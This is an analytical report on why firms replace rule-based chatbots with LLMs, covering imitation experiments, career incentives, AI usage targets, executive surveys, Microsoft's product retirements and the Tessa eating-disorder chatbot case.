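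According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Who Cares When Foreigners Adopt AI?*, firms that received the figures planned to put 10.13% of their investment into AI, compared with 8.33% in the control group. Baumann and colleagues found that for each percentage point a firm added to its estimate of the share of domestic peers that would invest, its own expected AI investment rate rose by 0.57 points. Expectations about foreign firms had no statistically significant effect.

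An earlier experiment in Italy gave a different result for AI. In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) gave similar information to half of around 3,000 firms. When a firm expected one percentage point more of its competitors to adopt advanced technologies, its own planned adoption of robots rose by 0.704 points. The researchers found no significant effect on planned AI adoption, though they could not rule out a modest one.

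Both experiments measured firms' plans, and UCLA Anderson Review points out that the Italian study did not check whether firms carried them out. The plans could also have involved almost any kind of AI, so neither result shows that firms copy each other in replacing rule-based systems.

Harvard D3, a research institute, describes two possible reasons for the response. Firms may fear falling behind their competitors, or they may treat their peers' behaviour as a sign that the technology is productive. Neither reason, in its simple form, explains why firms did not respond to adoption by foreign firms. A Spanish manufacturer could presumably learn something from a German one's success with AI. According to UCLA Anderson Review, firms also ignored adoption by foreign rivals that compete for their domestic customers. Perhaps firms see domestic peers as a better guide because they share a legal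 system and a language, and an LLM that answers well in German may do worse in Portuguese.

Firms' own circumstances also matter. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) examines when listed companies first adopted OpenAI's enterprise product. Companies with larger accumulated investments in research, software, or sales and administration were more likely to adopt in a given year. A one-unit increase in the logarithm of one plus investment per employee went with a 0.4-point higher chance of adoption for research and a 2-point higher chance for sales and administration. When the sample left out technology and research-heavy companies, only the link with research remained statistically significant. These findings fit the view that companies buy AI when they are well placed to use it. They don't rule out imitation, because the analysis compares companies within the same year and so would not show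 a wave of purchases that affected all kinds of companies at once.

Firms may gain slightly from having other AI users around them, which would suggest that copying is not only fashion. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025), using 49,028 yearly observations of firms, finds that a 10% larger pool of AI workers at other firms went with about 0.05% higher productivity. The association came mainly from AI workers at firms with flat hierarchies, and the link with the general pool disappeared once those workers were counted separately. If the association reflects learning, the gain depends a good deal on which firms a company learns from.

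### Investors and exaggerated claims

Investors could add to the pressure if they rewarded companies for announcing AI, regardless of what the AI did. The evidence from share prices is mixed. Companies that adopted AI for marketing to other businesses earned higher stock returns than industry peers without it. But Lui, Lee and Ngai (2022) studied announcements of AI investment by 62 listed American companies and found that share prices fell by nearly 2% on average on the day of the announcement. Neither result separates companies that replaced a working script from those that added something new, and share prices could also rise because investors expected the AI to work.

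Some companies evidently believed that AI claims would attract money. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false claims about their use of AI. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system meant people no longer needed to take orders, but people had to step in on the great majority of them. In April 2025 US prosecutors charged the founder of the shopping app Nate with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers overseas were completing them by hand.

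None of these cases was about an LLM replacing rule-based software. Presto's system, for example, was meant to take over work from restaurant staff. The cases still matter to anyone counting adoptions, because an insurer that copies a rival's announcement may be copying something the rival never did. They are also an extreme form of the gap Meyer and Rowan described between official structure and daily work, although that gap need not involve fraud.

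### Learning from others or just following them

Copying another organisation's decision is often reasonable. ESCP, a European business school, calls the urge to imitate rivals' AI hiring understandable, since imitation can look like a rational shortcut in uncertain markets. A small insurer can't afford the same evaluation as a large one. If the large insurer spent six months comparing an LLM with a script like the small insurer's, and would have returned to the script if the LLM had done worse, its decision is valuable evidence.

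A small insurer that copies a large one may not be able to see what the large one did. If the large insurer uses a hybrid system, in which an LLM talks to customers and rules calculate what the policy pays, customers see only the conversation. The small insurer might then buy an LLM and throw out its own rules, although its rival's success depended on keeping rules. Copying is therefore riskier when it means removing old software than when it means adding new software.

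Managers may also follow others because they fear falling behind, or because a mistake harms their reputation less when everyone else made it too. Researchers cannot distinguish these motives from learning by counting adopters, since all of them lead to more adoption after others have adopted.

An experiment could do better by varying two pieces of information separately. Researchers could tell some firms how many of their peers had replaced a script with an LLM, tell others how those peers' error rates had changed, and tell a third group both. Firms that were learning from their peers' results would hold back if error rates had risen, however many peers had switched. If firms based their decisions on the number of adopters even when they knew errors had increased, that would be good evidence of a bandwagon.

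Company records could help too. A firm that is learning should rely less on its peers once it has its own trial results, and should become more cautious after a similar firm reports a failure. To test this for the replacement of rule-based systems, researchers would need to know when each organisation turned off its old system, what its managers knew at the time about rivals' results, and whether anyone had run both systems on the same questions.

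## Careers of executives, managers and engineers

When an insurer replaces its script with an LLM, a manager proposes the change, an executive approves it and engineers build the new system, and each of them has a career to consider. Their superiors see the launch immediately but learn about wrong answers slowly, if at all. A manager, executive or engineer can therefore benefit from replacing a working script even when customers get worse answers. Nobody has to be dishonest, because people readily believe in projects that are good for them.

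### What results reveal about a manager

Economists call the effect of today's work on future pay and job offers a career concern. The standard model comes from Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*. An employer knows neither how talented a manager is nor how hard the manager works, and sees only the results:

$$y_t = \theta + a_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the result in period $t$, $\theta$ is talent, $a_t$ is effort and $\varepsilon_t$ is luck. Employers pay what they expect the manager to produce, so a good result raises later wages by making the manager look talented. The new estimate of talent is a weighted average of the old estimate and the latest result:

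$$m_{t+1} = \frac{h_t m_t + h_\varepsilon z_t}{h_t + h_\varepsilon}$$

The employer's old estimate of a person's talent is $m_t$, and $h_t$ is its precision. The latest result, minus the effort the employer expected, is $z_t$, and $h_\varepsilon$ measures how precisely one result reveals talent. The estimate becomes more precise as results accumulate, so one result matters a lot for a newcomer and very little for someone with a twenty-year record. Newcomers can't fool employers by working harder, because employers expect the extra effort, but a newcomer who worked less would look less talented.

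Holmström examined the economist Eugene Fama's claim that concern for reputation makes managers behave efficiently, and found it true only under narrow assumptions. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) later corrected some of the mathematics without qualitatively changing the results.

The model's treatment of risky projects is more relevant to LLMs. Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 50% chance that its head of customer service is talented, and two LLM projects each have a 60% chance of success overall. A system built in-house depends heavily on the manager, and would succeed 80% of the time under a talented one and 40% under anyone else. By Bayes' rule, success would raise the insurer's estimate that the manager is talented to 67%, and failure would lower it to 25%. A vendor's finished product depends less on the manager, and would succeed 62% of the time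 under a talented one and 58% under anyone else. Success would then raise the estimate only to 52%, and failure would lower it only to 47.5%.

The expected estimate is 50% in both cases, so a manager who dislikes risk prefers the vendor's product. Holmström writes that such managers like investments that leave them "protected by exogenous reasons for investment failure". The manager does not consider the money that the company stands to gain or lose.

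However, the same manager would be even safer doing nothing, which keeps the estimate at exactly 50%. The basic model therefore predicts that career concerns lead managers to keep the old script. Holmström mentioned several things that could reverse this prediction. Rewards might rise steeply with perceived talent, or managers who feel undervalued might take risks to prove themselves, which would make risk-taking itself a sign of talent. The career explanation for LLM adoption needs a condition like these, and promotions are a good candidate because they reward only people who exceed a threshold.

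### Why maintenance seldom earns a promotion

Suppose a promotion panel initially thinks an engineer is equally likely to be excellent or average. The engineer can spend the year maintaining the insurer's script or launching an LLM to replace it.

| What the panel sees | Chance if excellent | Chance if average | Panel's new estimate that the engineer is excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance, no serious error | 98% | 90% | 52% |
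| Maintenance, serious error | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| Successful launch | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| Failed launch | 30% | 60% | 33% |

If the panel promotes anyone it thinks at least 60% likely to be excellent, the engineer who maintains the script has no chance of promotion, however good their work, while the engineer who launches the LLM has a 55% chance. A sound script also runs well under an average engineer, so the panel learns almost nothing about the engineer from a year without problems. Good maintenance mostly prevents customer complaints, and a panel can't count complaints that were never made.

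The panel also has to judge whether the launch succeeded. Six months later, it can easily find out how many conversations the LLM handled. It can find out how many answers were wrong only if someone checks a sample, and it can compare that with the script only if someone measured how often the script was wrong before switching it off. If the panel settles for the number of conversations, the engineer's reward doesn't depend on whether the service improved.

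An organisation can fix much of this problem by measuring accuracy every month and crediting the people who keep it high. The career explanation should therefore apply mainly where nobody measures the quality of answers, which is also where a bad replacement is hardest to notice.

### Failing together and failing alone

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) describes managers who copy others to protect their reputations, even if this means ignoring useful evidence of their own. In an information cascade, by contrast, a company copies others because it thinks they are probably right.

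Suppose managers at two similar insurers decide in turn whether to buy the LLM, which is equally likely to be better or worse than the script. Each manager is equally likely to be able or not. An able manager's evaluation is right 80% of the time, and any other manager's is right 50% of the time. Scharfstein and Stein assume that able managers tend to make the same mistakes because they see the same evidence, which Moreno de Barreda (2011) calls "a piece of the same truth" in *Reputational Herding*. In the extreme case, all able managers reach the same conclusion. If employers take each manager's choice as a sign of that manager's own evaluation, they will judge the second manager as follows.

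| The second manager was | Chance that the second manager is able |
|---|---|
| Right, as was the first | 65% |
| Right, but the first was wrong | 53% |
| Wrong, as was the first | 46% |
| Wrong, but the first was right | 13% |

If two managers both fail, they may still both be competent, because the same evidence could have misled them. If only one fails, they can't both be competent, and people suspect that the one who failed is not.

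Now suppose the first manager bought the LLM but the second manager's evaluation favours the script. The two evaluations cancel out, so the LLM is again equally likely to be better or worse. At those odds the insurer would prefer to keep the script, because switching costs money. The second manager still buys the LLM, because buying it brings an average reputation of 56%, against 33% for keeping the script. Employers who understand this will learn nothing from the second purchase, but by then the manager has already ignored the evaluation.

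Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that this kind of herding generally does not require shared mistakes, although Scharfstein and Stein thought it did. If the managers' evaluations are independent, the second manager is indifferent only when the LLM was initially equally likely to be better or worse. If it initially had a 60% chance of being better, the second manager copies the first one's purchase.

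That can be expensive. Suppose the insurer would gain $1 million if the LLM is better and lose $2 million if it is worse. With a 60% chance that it is better, buying loses $200,000 on average. The manager still buys, because these employers judge managers by whether they were right and ignore the size of the loss. This could matter a lot for LLMs if they usually do well but their rare errors are expensive.

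In this model, though, the second manager would have had the same reason to keep a script if the first insurer had kept its own. Reputational herding can explain why LLMs spread quickly once prominent companies had bought them, but not why those companies went first. Before then, it may have helped scripts survive for years.

### What chief executives tell pollsters

In two surveys, many chief executives linked their job security to their company's success with AI. Dataiku's *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026) reports a Harris Poll survey of 900 CEOs in eight countries, all at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. In February and March 2026, 80% of them said their job would be at risk if AI failed by the end of the year. BCG's *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), published in January, covers 2,360 executives in 16 markets, including 640 CEOs.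 Half of the CEOs agreed that their job stability depended on getting AI investments and strategy right by 2026.

Neither result shows that CEOs feel safer if they adopt AI. A CEO who expects to be fired over a failed AI project has a good reason to test it carefully, or to leave a working script alone. In *The vast majority of CEOs are fearful of losing their jobs* (Mollman, 2025), which covered Dataiku's survey from the year before, Dataiku's chief executive said that CEOs feared moving too fast as well as too slowly. In that survey, 74% of CEOs saw their jobs at risk, but the 500 polled were all in Europe and the United States, so the rise to 80% may partly reflect the later survey's wider sample.

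The Dataiku release also gives inconsistent figures. One is 78% in the title and 80% in the text, and the share of CEOs whose boards are pressing for measurable AI results is 62% in one place and 67% in another.

Cisco's *How CEOs see AI in 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring a fear of being left behind. Of 2,500 CEOs in 23 countries, 65% feared that their business was missing opportunities because it invested too little. Dataiku, by contrast, found that 65% of its respondents were more concerned about over-investing while vendors compete without a clear leader, and 35% were more concerned about under-investing while they wait for a winner. Dataiku interprets this as a fear of committing too early.

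Each answer suits the commercial interests of the company that paid for the survey. Cisco sells the equipment that AI investment requires, and Dataiku sells software for running AI from many vendors, which appeals to anyone afraid of choosing the wrong vendor. The two questions also differ enough that one CEO could sincerely say yes to both.

BCG asked CEOs which statement best reflected how they felt about investing in AI. Only 26% in the United Kingdom and 23% in the United States said they felt pressured to act or risk falling behind, compared with 8% in Greater China and 3% in India. In every region, far more CEOs said they were confident that AI would pay off. Some may have been reluctant to admit to pressure, but taken at face value, their answers are evidence against the career explanation.

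BCG also classes about 70% of CEOs as "Pragmatists", who, in its press release's words, "only invest when they see evident value and low risk". This is weaker contrary evidence than if the CEOs had said it themselves, because BCG sorted them with a statistical method that used their AI spending, staff training, hours of study, mood and confidence, none of which measures whether a CEO waits for evidence. The label also fits poorly with BCG's finding that only 6% of organisations would cut their AI investment if it failed to deliver the desired financial impact within a year.

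CEOs commonly keep investing in AI without seeing a clear return. The accounting firm PwC surveyed 4,454 CEOs in late 2025, and 56% had seen no significant financial benefit from AI, according to BusinessWorld's *For CEOs this 2026* (2026). IBM Institute for Business Value's *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026) reports that nearly half of CEOs in 2024 expected AI to be mainly driving growth by 2026, but only 10% of the 2,000 surveyed in 2026 said it was. The comparison is rough because IBM asked about generative AI in 2024 and about agents in 2026. CEOs might keep spending because stopping would look like an admission of failure, or because they reasonably expect better models to make the investment worthwhile. The surveys don't distinguish between these motives.

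Dataiku found that the share of CEOs confident about deploying agents at scale fell from 41% to 31% in a year, yet 83% still planned to have agents in full production in 2026. At least half of those surveyed therefore planned to deploy agents without being confident about doing so at scale. This suggests that something other than confidence in the technology may be driving the decision, although a production deployment can be small and so may not require confidence about deploying at scale.

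Dataiku's *71% of CIOs Say They Have Until Mid-2026 to Prove AI Value*, based on another Harris Poll survey, found that 85% of 600 chief information officers expected their pay to depend on measurable AI outcomes. But 74% regretted at least one major choice of AI vendor or platform from the previous 18 months, and 85% said that problems tracing or explaining AI's output had already delayed or stopped projects.

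The people who manage companies' data seem more sceptical of AI than their bosses. In a Dataiku survey covered by Virtualization Review (2025), 73% of data leaders said top executives underestimated how hard it is to make AI reliable, and 52% had delayed or blocked agents over concerns about transparency. Many data leaders evidently think they can slow the adoption of AI without ending their careers.

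All of these sponsors sell AI, equipment for it or advice about it, and none of the published results covers replacing rule-based software. A CEO who worries about AI strategy may be thinking of new products or staff costs. The surveys therefore show that leaders of large companies have the motive, but not that it has led anyone to replace a working rule-based system.

### When using AI becomes the target

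Some employers now measure how much their engineers use AI. Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI tools each week and ranked staff by how many tokens they consumed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon employees admit to using AI unnecessarily*, which summarises Financial Times reporting. Some employees responded by running an in-house agent on unnecessary tasks to raise their totals, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". Gergely Orosz describes similar behaviour at Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce in *The Pulse*.

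It is less clear how much these usage numbers affect careers. Amazon officially said that they did not count in performance reviews, but one employee quoted by The Decoder said that "managers are looking at it". Fortune (2026) could not tell whether high usage at Amazon earned employees much more than goodwill.

Meta's head of human resources told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a main criterion in 2026 reviews, according to *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. An employee then built an unofficial leaderboard that ranked more than 85,000 colleagues by token use. The top user had consumed about 281 billion tokens in 30 days, worth around $1.4 million at one model's list price. Meta cut nearly 8,000 jobs in May, and 26 employees have sued, alleging that the company considered AI use when choosing whom to dismiss.

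The best measurements come from *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a study of a large medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant. The mandate got many people to try the assistant for the first time. But monthly totals clustered at the 200-query minimum, and 31% of queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work.

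The company later halved the target at different times in different branches, which let the researchers estimate the effect. Queries fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task ones accounted for about 90% of the drop. The change in useful queries was small and statistically insignificant, while monthly sales among sales staff rose by 7%. The higher target had apparently added mostly useless queries and interfered somewhat with employees' real jobs.

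None of these reports mentions a rule-based system that the AI tools replaced, but a usage target could encourage a team to replace one. A script uses no tokens, so a customer-service team could meet a target for AI use by sending the LLM questions that the script already answers correctly. Management would then see adoption rise.

Employers can also notice the problem and change course, as the medical-device company did. *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Amazon told its engineers to judge AI by its effect on customers and the business, and warned that treating usage as a performance target can raise costs.

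### Choosing technology for a CV

Engineers also have the wider job market to think about. Programmers joke about "résumé-driven development", which means choosing a technology because it will look good on a CV. Fritzsch, Wyrich and colleagues surveyed 591 people in the summer of 2020 to find out whether it was real (*Résumé-Driven Development*, 2021). 558 answered as software professionals or students and 130 as people involved in hiring, including some who answered as both.

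Among the software professionals and students, 82% believed working with trending technologies made them more attractive to employers, but only about 42% thought it made them better developers. About 20% said they had knowingly chosen a trending technology that was not ideal for the job. That is a substantial share to admit to a professional lapse. But one such choice in a career was enough to count, so it does not mean that a fifth of projects use the wrong technology.

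Other answers suggest that most engineers resist the temptation. They ranked four influences on their choice of technology from 1 (least important) to 4 (most important). System requirements averaged 3.54, the skills of current staff 3.06, and trending technologies 1.72, just ahead of the skills of potential future hires. However, respondents may have ranked the reasons that sounded most respectable first.

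Engineers may also be wrong about what employers want. Of those involved in hiring, 39% preferred candidates with experience of established technologies, 20% preferred candidates with experience of the latest ones, and the rest were neutral or had no opinion. Yet about 59% said trends influenced the technologies in their job advertisements. An engineer who reads these advertisements would reasonably conclude that the newest tools matter most.

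About 90% of the respondents lived in Germany, and the survey predates ChatGPT, so employers' preferences may well have changed. The survey covered trending technologies in general, and its examples included blockchain and the machine-learning library TensorFlow. The finding could also apply to LLMs, but the survey doesn't show that it does.

### Comparing promotions with what happened later

Promotion records would test the career explanation better than asking people about their motives. Researchers could find managers whose organisations had a working script, record whether they replaced it with an LLM, and compare their promotions over the next few years with the accuracy of their systems. The career explanation predicts that managers who launched an LLM advanced faster even where its answers were worse. If only those whose systems improved advanced faster, promotions would be rewarding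 good judgement. The researchers would need to account for ambition, since ambitious people may both launch more projects and win more promotions whatever they launch.

In Holmström's model, a single result matters most for people whom employers don't yet know well, so newcomers should be more eager than veterans to work on projects that could build their reputations. The German survey gives this little support. Less experienced respondents were slightly more likely to think that trending technologies made them attractive to employers, but experience was not a significant predictor of résumé-driven attitudes once the researchers controlled for other factors.

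An experiment could also separate managers' concern for their reputations from honest uncertainty about which system works better. Researchers could show every manager a trial in which the rule-based script beat the LLM, and send the results to only some of their boards. Managers who were merely unsure should respond to the evidence whether or not their boards had seen it. Managers protecting their reputations would be more likely to keep the script if their boards had seen the results, because keeping it would then be easy to defend.

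Employers that set targets for AI use could run the easiest test of whether those targets lead branches to retire reliable scripts. They could change the targets branch by branch, as the medical-device company did, and record which branches retired their scripts and how many wrong answers customers received before and after. If branches with high targets retired more scripts that had outperformed the LLM, the targets would be the likely cause.

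## Vendors that withdraw the older product

An insurer that is content with its scripted chatbot may still lose it, because many organisations rent the software their chatbots run on. When the supplier closes that service, the customer has to move the script elsewhere or replace it. If this explanation is right, the supplier is partly responsible for the decision to adopt an LLM, and the customer's managers may never have compared the two systems.

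### Four retirements at Microsoft

Microsoft's Language Understanding Intelligence Service (LUIS) was an intent classifier that developers connected to their own scripted replies. In September 2022, a Microsoft moderator announced in *Retirement announcement* (YutongTie-MSFT, 2022) that LUIS would close on 1 October 2025. Microsoft later kept part of the service open for another six months in response to customer feedback, according to *Announcing the Extension of Some Language Understanding Intelligence Service (LUIS) Functionality* (Fraser, 2025). Microsoft's documentation confirms that every request to LUIS has failed since 31 March 2026.

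When Microsoft closed LUIS, it told customers to move to Conversational Language Understanding (CLU), another intent classifier, so the closure did not itself push anyone towards an LLM. But CLU's manual page now has a notice that Microsoft will retire CLU too, on 31 March 2029. The notice is dated 30 March 2026, the day before LUIS stopped working, according to *Diff Insight Report* (2026), a machine-written digest of changes to Microsoft's documentation. Customers who had just moved to CLU therefore had three years to move again. This time Microsoft recommends its Foundry models, a catalogue of hosted AI models that includes OpenAI's GPT series, for existing work and all new projects.

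Custom Question Answering closes on the same day, and Microsoft gives its customers the same advice. The tool extracts pairs of questions and answers from an organisation's manuals and web pages, lets staff edit them, and answers each customer with the best match. It works almost like a script, and Microsoft was still promoting it for that reason in November 2025. *Announcing Azure Language in Foundry Tools for deterministic, privacy-first agents* (2025) described a helpdesk that retrieves approved steps and gives "a correct, consistent and policy-compliant answer every time". Microsoft published the retirement notice about four months later.

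Power BI is Microsoft's software for business reports and charts. Its Q&A tool lets people type questions about their data, and report authors can improve the results by defining synonyms and relationships between words. In December 2025, Microsoft announced that it would close Q&A in December 2026 in favour of Copilot, its LLM assistant (Microsoft, 2025). In September 2026, the Power BI team postponed the closure to February 2027 to give customers more time (mohammadali, 2026). Reports that still contain a Q&A box will then show an error in its place.

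| Product | First notice | Closing date | Recommended replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUIS | September 2022 | 31 March 2026, after an extension | CLU, another intent classifier |
| CLU | March 2026 | 31 March 2029 | Foundry models |
| Custom Question Answering | March 2026 | 31 March 2029 | Foundry models |
| Power BI Q&A | December 2025 | February 2027, after an extension | Copilot |

As of December 2026, none of these closures has forced a customer to move from an older tool to an LLM. LUIS customers could choose another classifier, and the other three products still work. Microsoft's withdrawals therefore explain few of the replacements so far, though they may explain many between 2027 and 2029. Microsoft's advice on new projects could have an effect sooner, since few developers want to build on a service with a published closing date.

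### What Copilot costs a Power BI customer

Q&A worked for customers who had only Power BI Pro, an ordinary per-user licence. Copilot also requires the organisation to rent a Fabric capacity, a block of Microsoft's computing power that its users share. The smallest capacity that qualifies is F2. Neoral (2026) adds in *Copilot v Power BI* that an administrator must enable Copilot and that the capacity must be in a supported region.

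When Fabric went on sale, Microsoft's list price for an F2 capacity in the western United States was $262.80 a month, pay-as-you-go. Users on capacities smaller than F64 still need a Pro licence, which cost $14 per user per month in July 2026, according to the consultancy EPC Group (2026). A firm with 20 Pro users pays $280 a month for licences, so running an F2 all the time would nearly double its bill. With a one-year commitment, at the rate EPC Group found in October 2026, the F2 costs about $156 a month and raises the bill by 56%. For a firm with 500 users, the same F2 adds only 2–4%, though that many people might well need a larger capacity. An F64 cost $8,409.60 a month at launch.

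Webb (2026), in *M365 Copilot and Power BI*, recommends another route, which is to ask questions of Power BI data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. He describes this as easy to set up, cheap to use and capable of great results. It needs a separate Microsoft 365 Copilot licence, so it is cheap for a company that already pays for those licences but much less so for one that would have to buy them to replace a tool that came with Pro.

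Microsoft is withdrawing Q&A even from customers who can't buy its replacement, Copilot. Some of these are software companies that embed Q&A in their own products. In December 2025 Microsoft told those using its developer platform that Copilot support would arrive "in the coming months", but by September 2026 it had no plans to provide that support. Copilot is also missing from Microsoft's sovereign clouds, which are separate data centres for governments and other customers with strict rules about data. The Power BI team attributes this to the availability of GPUs, the chips that run LLMs.

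The retirement will leave people who had a tool without one, so it doesn't look like an upgrade. It seems more likely that the supplier no longer wants to pay for the old product.

### Why a supplier would close a product that works

Keeping two products means paying for two sets of engineers, security fixes and manuals. Much of that cost stays the same however few customers remain, so the old product becomes less profitable as people leave it. Suppose a supplier has $N$ customers on its old classifier, each of whom brings in $r$ a year after running costs, while maintenance costs a fixed amount $F$. If it closes the classifier, a share $s$ of the customers will move to its LLM, which earns $m$ per customer. Closing the classifier pays when

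$$sNm > Nr - F, \quad\text{or}\quad s > \frac{Nr-F}{Nm}.$$

With 1,000 customers, $r$ of $1,000, $m$ of $800 and maintenance of $600,000, the supplier gains if more than half the customers stay, even though it earns less from each than before. If maintenance cost only $100,000, closing the classifier would lose money even if everyone stayed.

How many customers stay depends largely on how hard it is to leave. LUIS customers described the difficulty of switching in their replies to the 2022 notice. One, who signed as Sebastian, ran a product that had to understand orders such as two portions of sushi, each with nigiri and two maki, plus a tuna pizza. LUIS could return the maki as part of the sushi and keep the pizza separate. CLU did not support this kind of nesting, and Sebastian had tried and failed to reproduce it. Another customer, Yury Aslamov, had been completely satisfied with LUIS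 and asked about buying the model to run locally. Microsoft warns in its migration guide that developers have to rewrite the code that handles the classifier's output.

This could push a customer to an LLM it would not otherwise have chosen. Suppose the customer pays $1,000 a year for its classifier. Moving to the same supplier's LLM would cost $5,000, and then $1,500 a year. A rival sells an equally good classifier for $1,000 a year, but switching to it would cost $20,000, because staff would have to rebuild every connection and get the new supplier through security checks.

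| Option | Cost over three years |
|---|---|
| Keep the old classifier | $3,000 |
| Same supplier's LLM | $9,500 |
| Rival's classifier | $23,000 |

While the old classifier is available, the customer will switch to the LLM only if it expects better answers to be worth at least $6,500. Once the supplier withdraws the classifier, the customer will take the LLM even if the LLM's answers are worse, as long as the additional errors cost the customer less than $13,500. The customer doesn't count errors that cost only its own users.

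Switching costs can also work against the supplier, because a customer that has to rewrite its software anyway has less reason to stay than one that could keep the old product. If moving to the rival cost $6,000 in this example, the rival's classifier would be cheaper, at $9,000. LUIS customers could export their intents and example phrases as a file, which made leaving easier, and they already owned their scripted replies. Retiring a product therefore spreads LLMs most where customers' work is hard to move and no rival still sells the older kind of tool.

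Suppliers may also want to recover what they have spent on AI. Closing a tool that came with an ordinary licence and pointing its users to one that consumes paid capacity helps them do that. But a supplier with no AI investment would still want to stop maintaining a shrinking product, so we can't tell from the closures alone which motive mattered more. None of Microsoft's notices mentions revenue.

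### Bundles and price rises

A supplier can also sell AI without withdrawing an older product, by adding the AI to a package that customers already buy and raising the price for everyone. In January 2025 Google added its Gemini assistant to its Workspace office software and raised the price of a common business plan from $12 to $14 per user per month. A company on that plan pays for Gemini whether or not anyone uses it. At the next budget review, managers have to justify the whole price of a separate scripted helpdesk, while Gemini seems to cost nothing extra.

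Microsoft raised the price of its consumer Microsoft 365 plans when it added Copilot. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued the company in October 2025, alleging that it had misled about 2.7 million subscribers by telling them to accept the increase or cancel. Subscribers could also switch to a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, but the regulator said they could find it only by starting to cancel. Microsoft later apologised and offered refunds. The case did not involve a rule-based system, but it suggests that AI adoption figures need careful reading, because many people who become AI customers through such a bundle may not have known that they could refuse.

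Other suppliers have closed comparable products. Tableau, a Power BI rival owned by Salesforce, removed its Ask Data tool from its cloud service in February 2024 and from later versions of the software that customers run themselves. Tableau said advances in language technology had made a better interface possible, and it directed users to a new product, Tableau Pulse. Pulse is a hybrid system that calculates its findings with conventional statistics and uses an LLM to phrase them, so customers gave up less consistency than the word "AI" suggests. Pulse was available only in the cloud at launch, so customers with their own servers were in much the same position as Power BI's sovereign-cloud users.

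Amazon ended support for the first version of its chatbot builder, Lex, in September 2025, but the second version also sorts messages into intents. Like the end of LUIS, this was an ordinary software retirement that happened during the AI boom. Whether a retirement is evidence of forced LLM adoption depends on what the supplier offered instead. In two better-known cases, Google and Amazon have been moving users of Google Assistant and the original Alexa to LLM-based successors.

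### Tessa, a chatbot that changed without its owner's approval

Tessa was a scripted chatbot for people at risk of an eating disorder. Researchers wrote its conversations about body image, and a company called Cass ran it. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (Fitzsimmons-Craft, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of Tessa with 700 American women aged 18 to 30 who were at high risk. Half of the women, chosen at random, got access to Tessa, and the rest went on a waiting list.

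The women with access to Tessa became less concerned about their weight and shape than those on the waiting list. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations at both three and six months, which psychologists usually call a small effect. Overall eating disorder symptoms also improved more after three months, but that difference was no longer significant at six. Tessa had no detectable effect on how far women accepted thinness as an ideal. Women in the chatbot group had a little over twice the odds of remaining free of a diagnosable eating disorder at both points, which is probably the most important result. Since the other group received nothing, the trial doesn't show how Tessa compares with a human counsellor or an LLM.

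In *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (2022), Chan and colleagues reviewed real conversations with Tessa and found that some scripted replies could encourage harm when users wrote something unexpected. After one user listed reasons for hating themselves, Tessa encouraged them to keep recognising their great qualities. The researchers could read such exchanges and rewrite the script, and they did so repeatedly.

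The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered Tessa to the public from 2022. That year Cass added a generative AI question-and-answer feature. At the end of May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, reported that Tessa had recommended losing one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day. That is common dieting advice, but it is dangerous for many of the people NEDA serves. NEDA took Tessa offline within about a day.

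Cass and NEDA disagree about whether NEDA approved the change. Kate Wells of the American broadcaster NPR reported in *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) that Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said the new feature was part of a systems upgrade that NEDA's contract covered. NEDA says Cass neither consulted it nor asked for authorisation. Both accounts could be true if the contract allowed upgrades in general terms.

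Cass added a generative feature alongside the script, and that feature probably produced the advice, because the researchers had written nothing like it. This change matters more here than the staffing changes at NEDA, but people often leave it out. Because NEDA was closing its human-staffed helpline at the time, they tell the story as one of a chatbot that replaced workers and then failed. The trial had tested a version in which an expert could read every sentence in advance. The upgraded version kept the same name and the charity's endorsement, but nobody had tested it in a trial.

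Microsoft's customers know when their product will close, whereas NEDA says it learned of the change only after users had received the advice. An organisation can ask for a contract that requires its approval before the supplier adds a generative feature, but few buyers of a scripted chatbot would have thought to do so in 2022.

### How well the vendors' reasons hold up

Suppliers defend these closures. In its December 2025 notice, Microsoft argued that Copilot answers questions about data more accurately and flexibly than Q&A, and that a single tool would reduce confusion between overlapping features. The long notice periods also count in Microsoft's favour.

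The claim about flexibility is the easiest to believe, because older classifiers are bad at handling questions that nobody planned for. The claim about accuracy also has some independent support. In *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024), researchers at Amazon, compared seven LLMs with trained classifiers and found that the LLMs were more accurate but slower. A hybrid that sent a message to the LLM only when the classifier was uncertain came within 2% of the LLM's accuracy with half the delay, which is also a good argument for keeping the classifier.

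That study did not test Microsoft's products, and Microsoft's retirement notices include no error rates for Q&A or Copilot. Webb, who praises the results, has long worked for Microsoft, and his post opens by saying that Power BI specialists are probably under pressure from managers to do "something, anything with AI". Neoral, an independent data architect, is more cautious and stresses that Copilot's answers depend on how well the underlying data is prepared. After February 2027, customers will no longer be able to test Q&A against Copilot.

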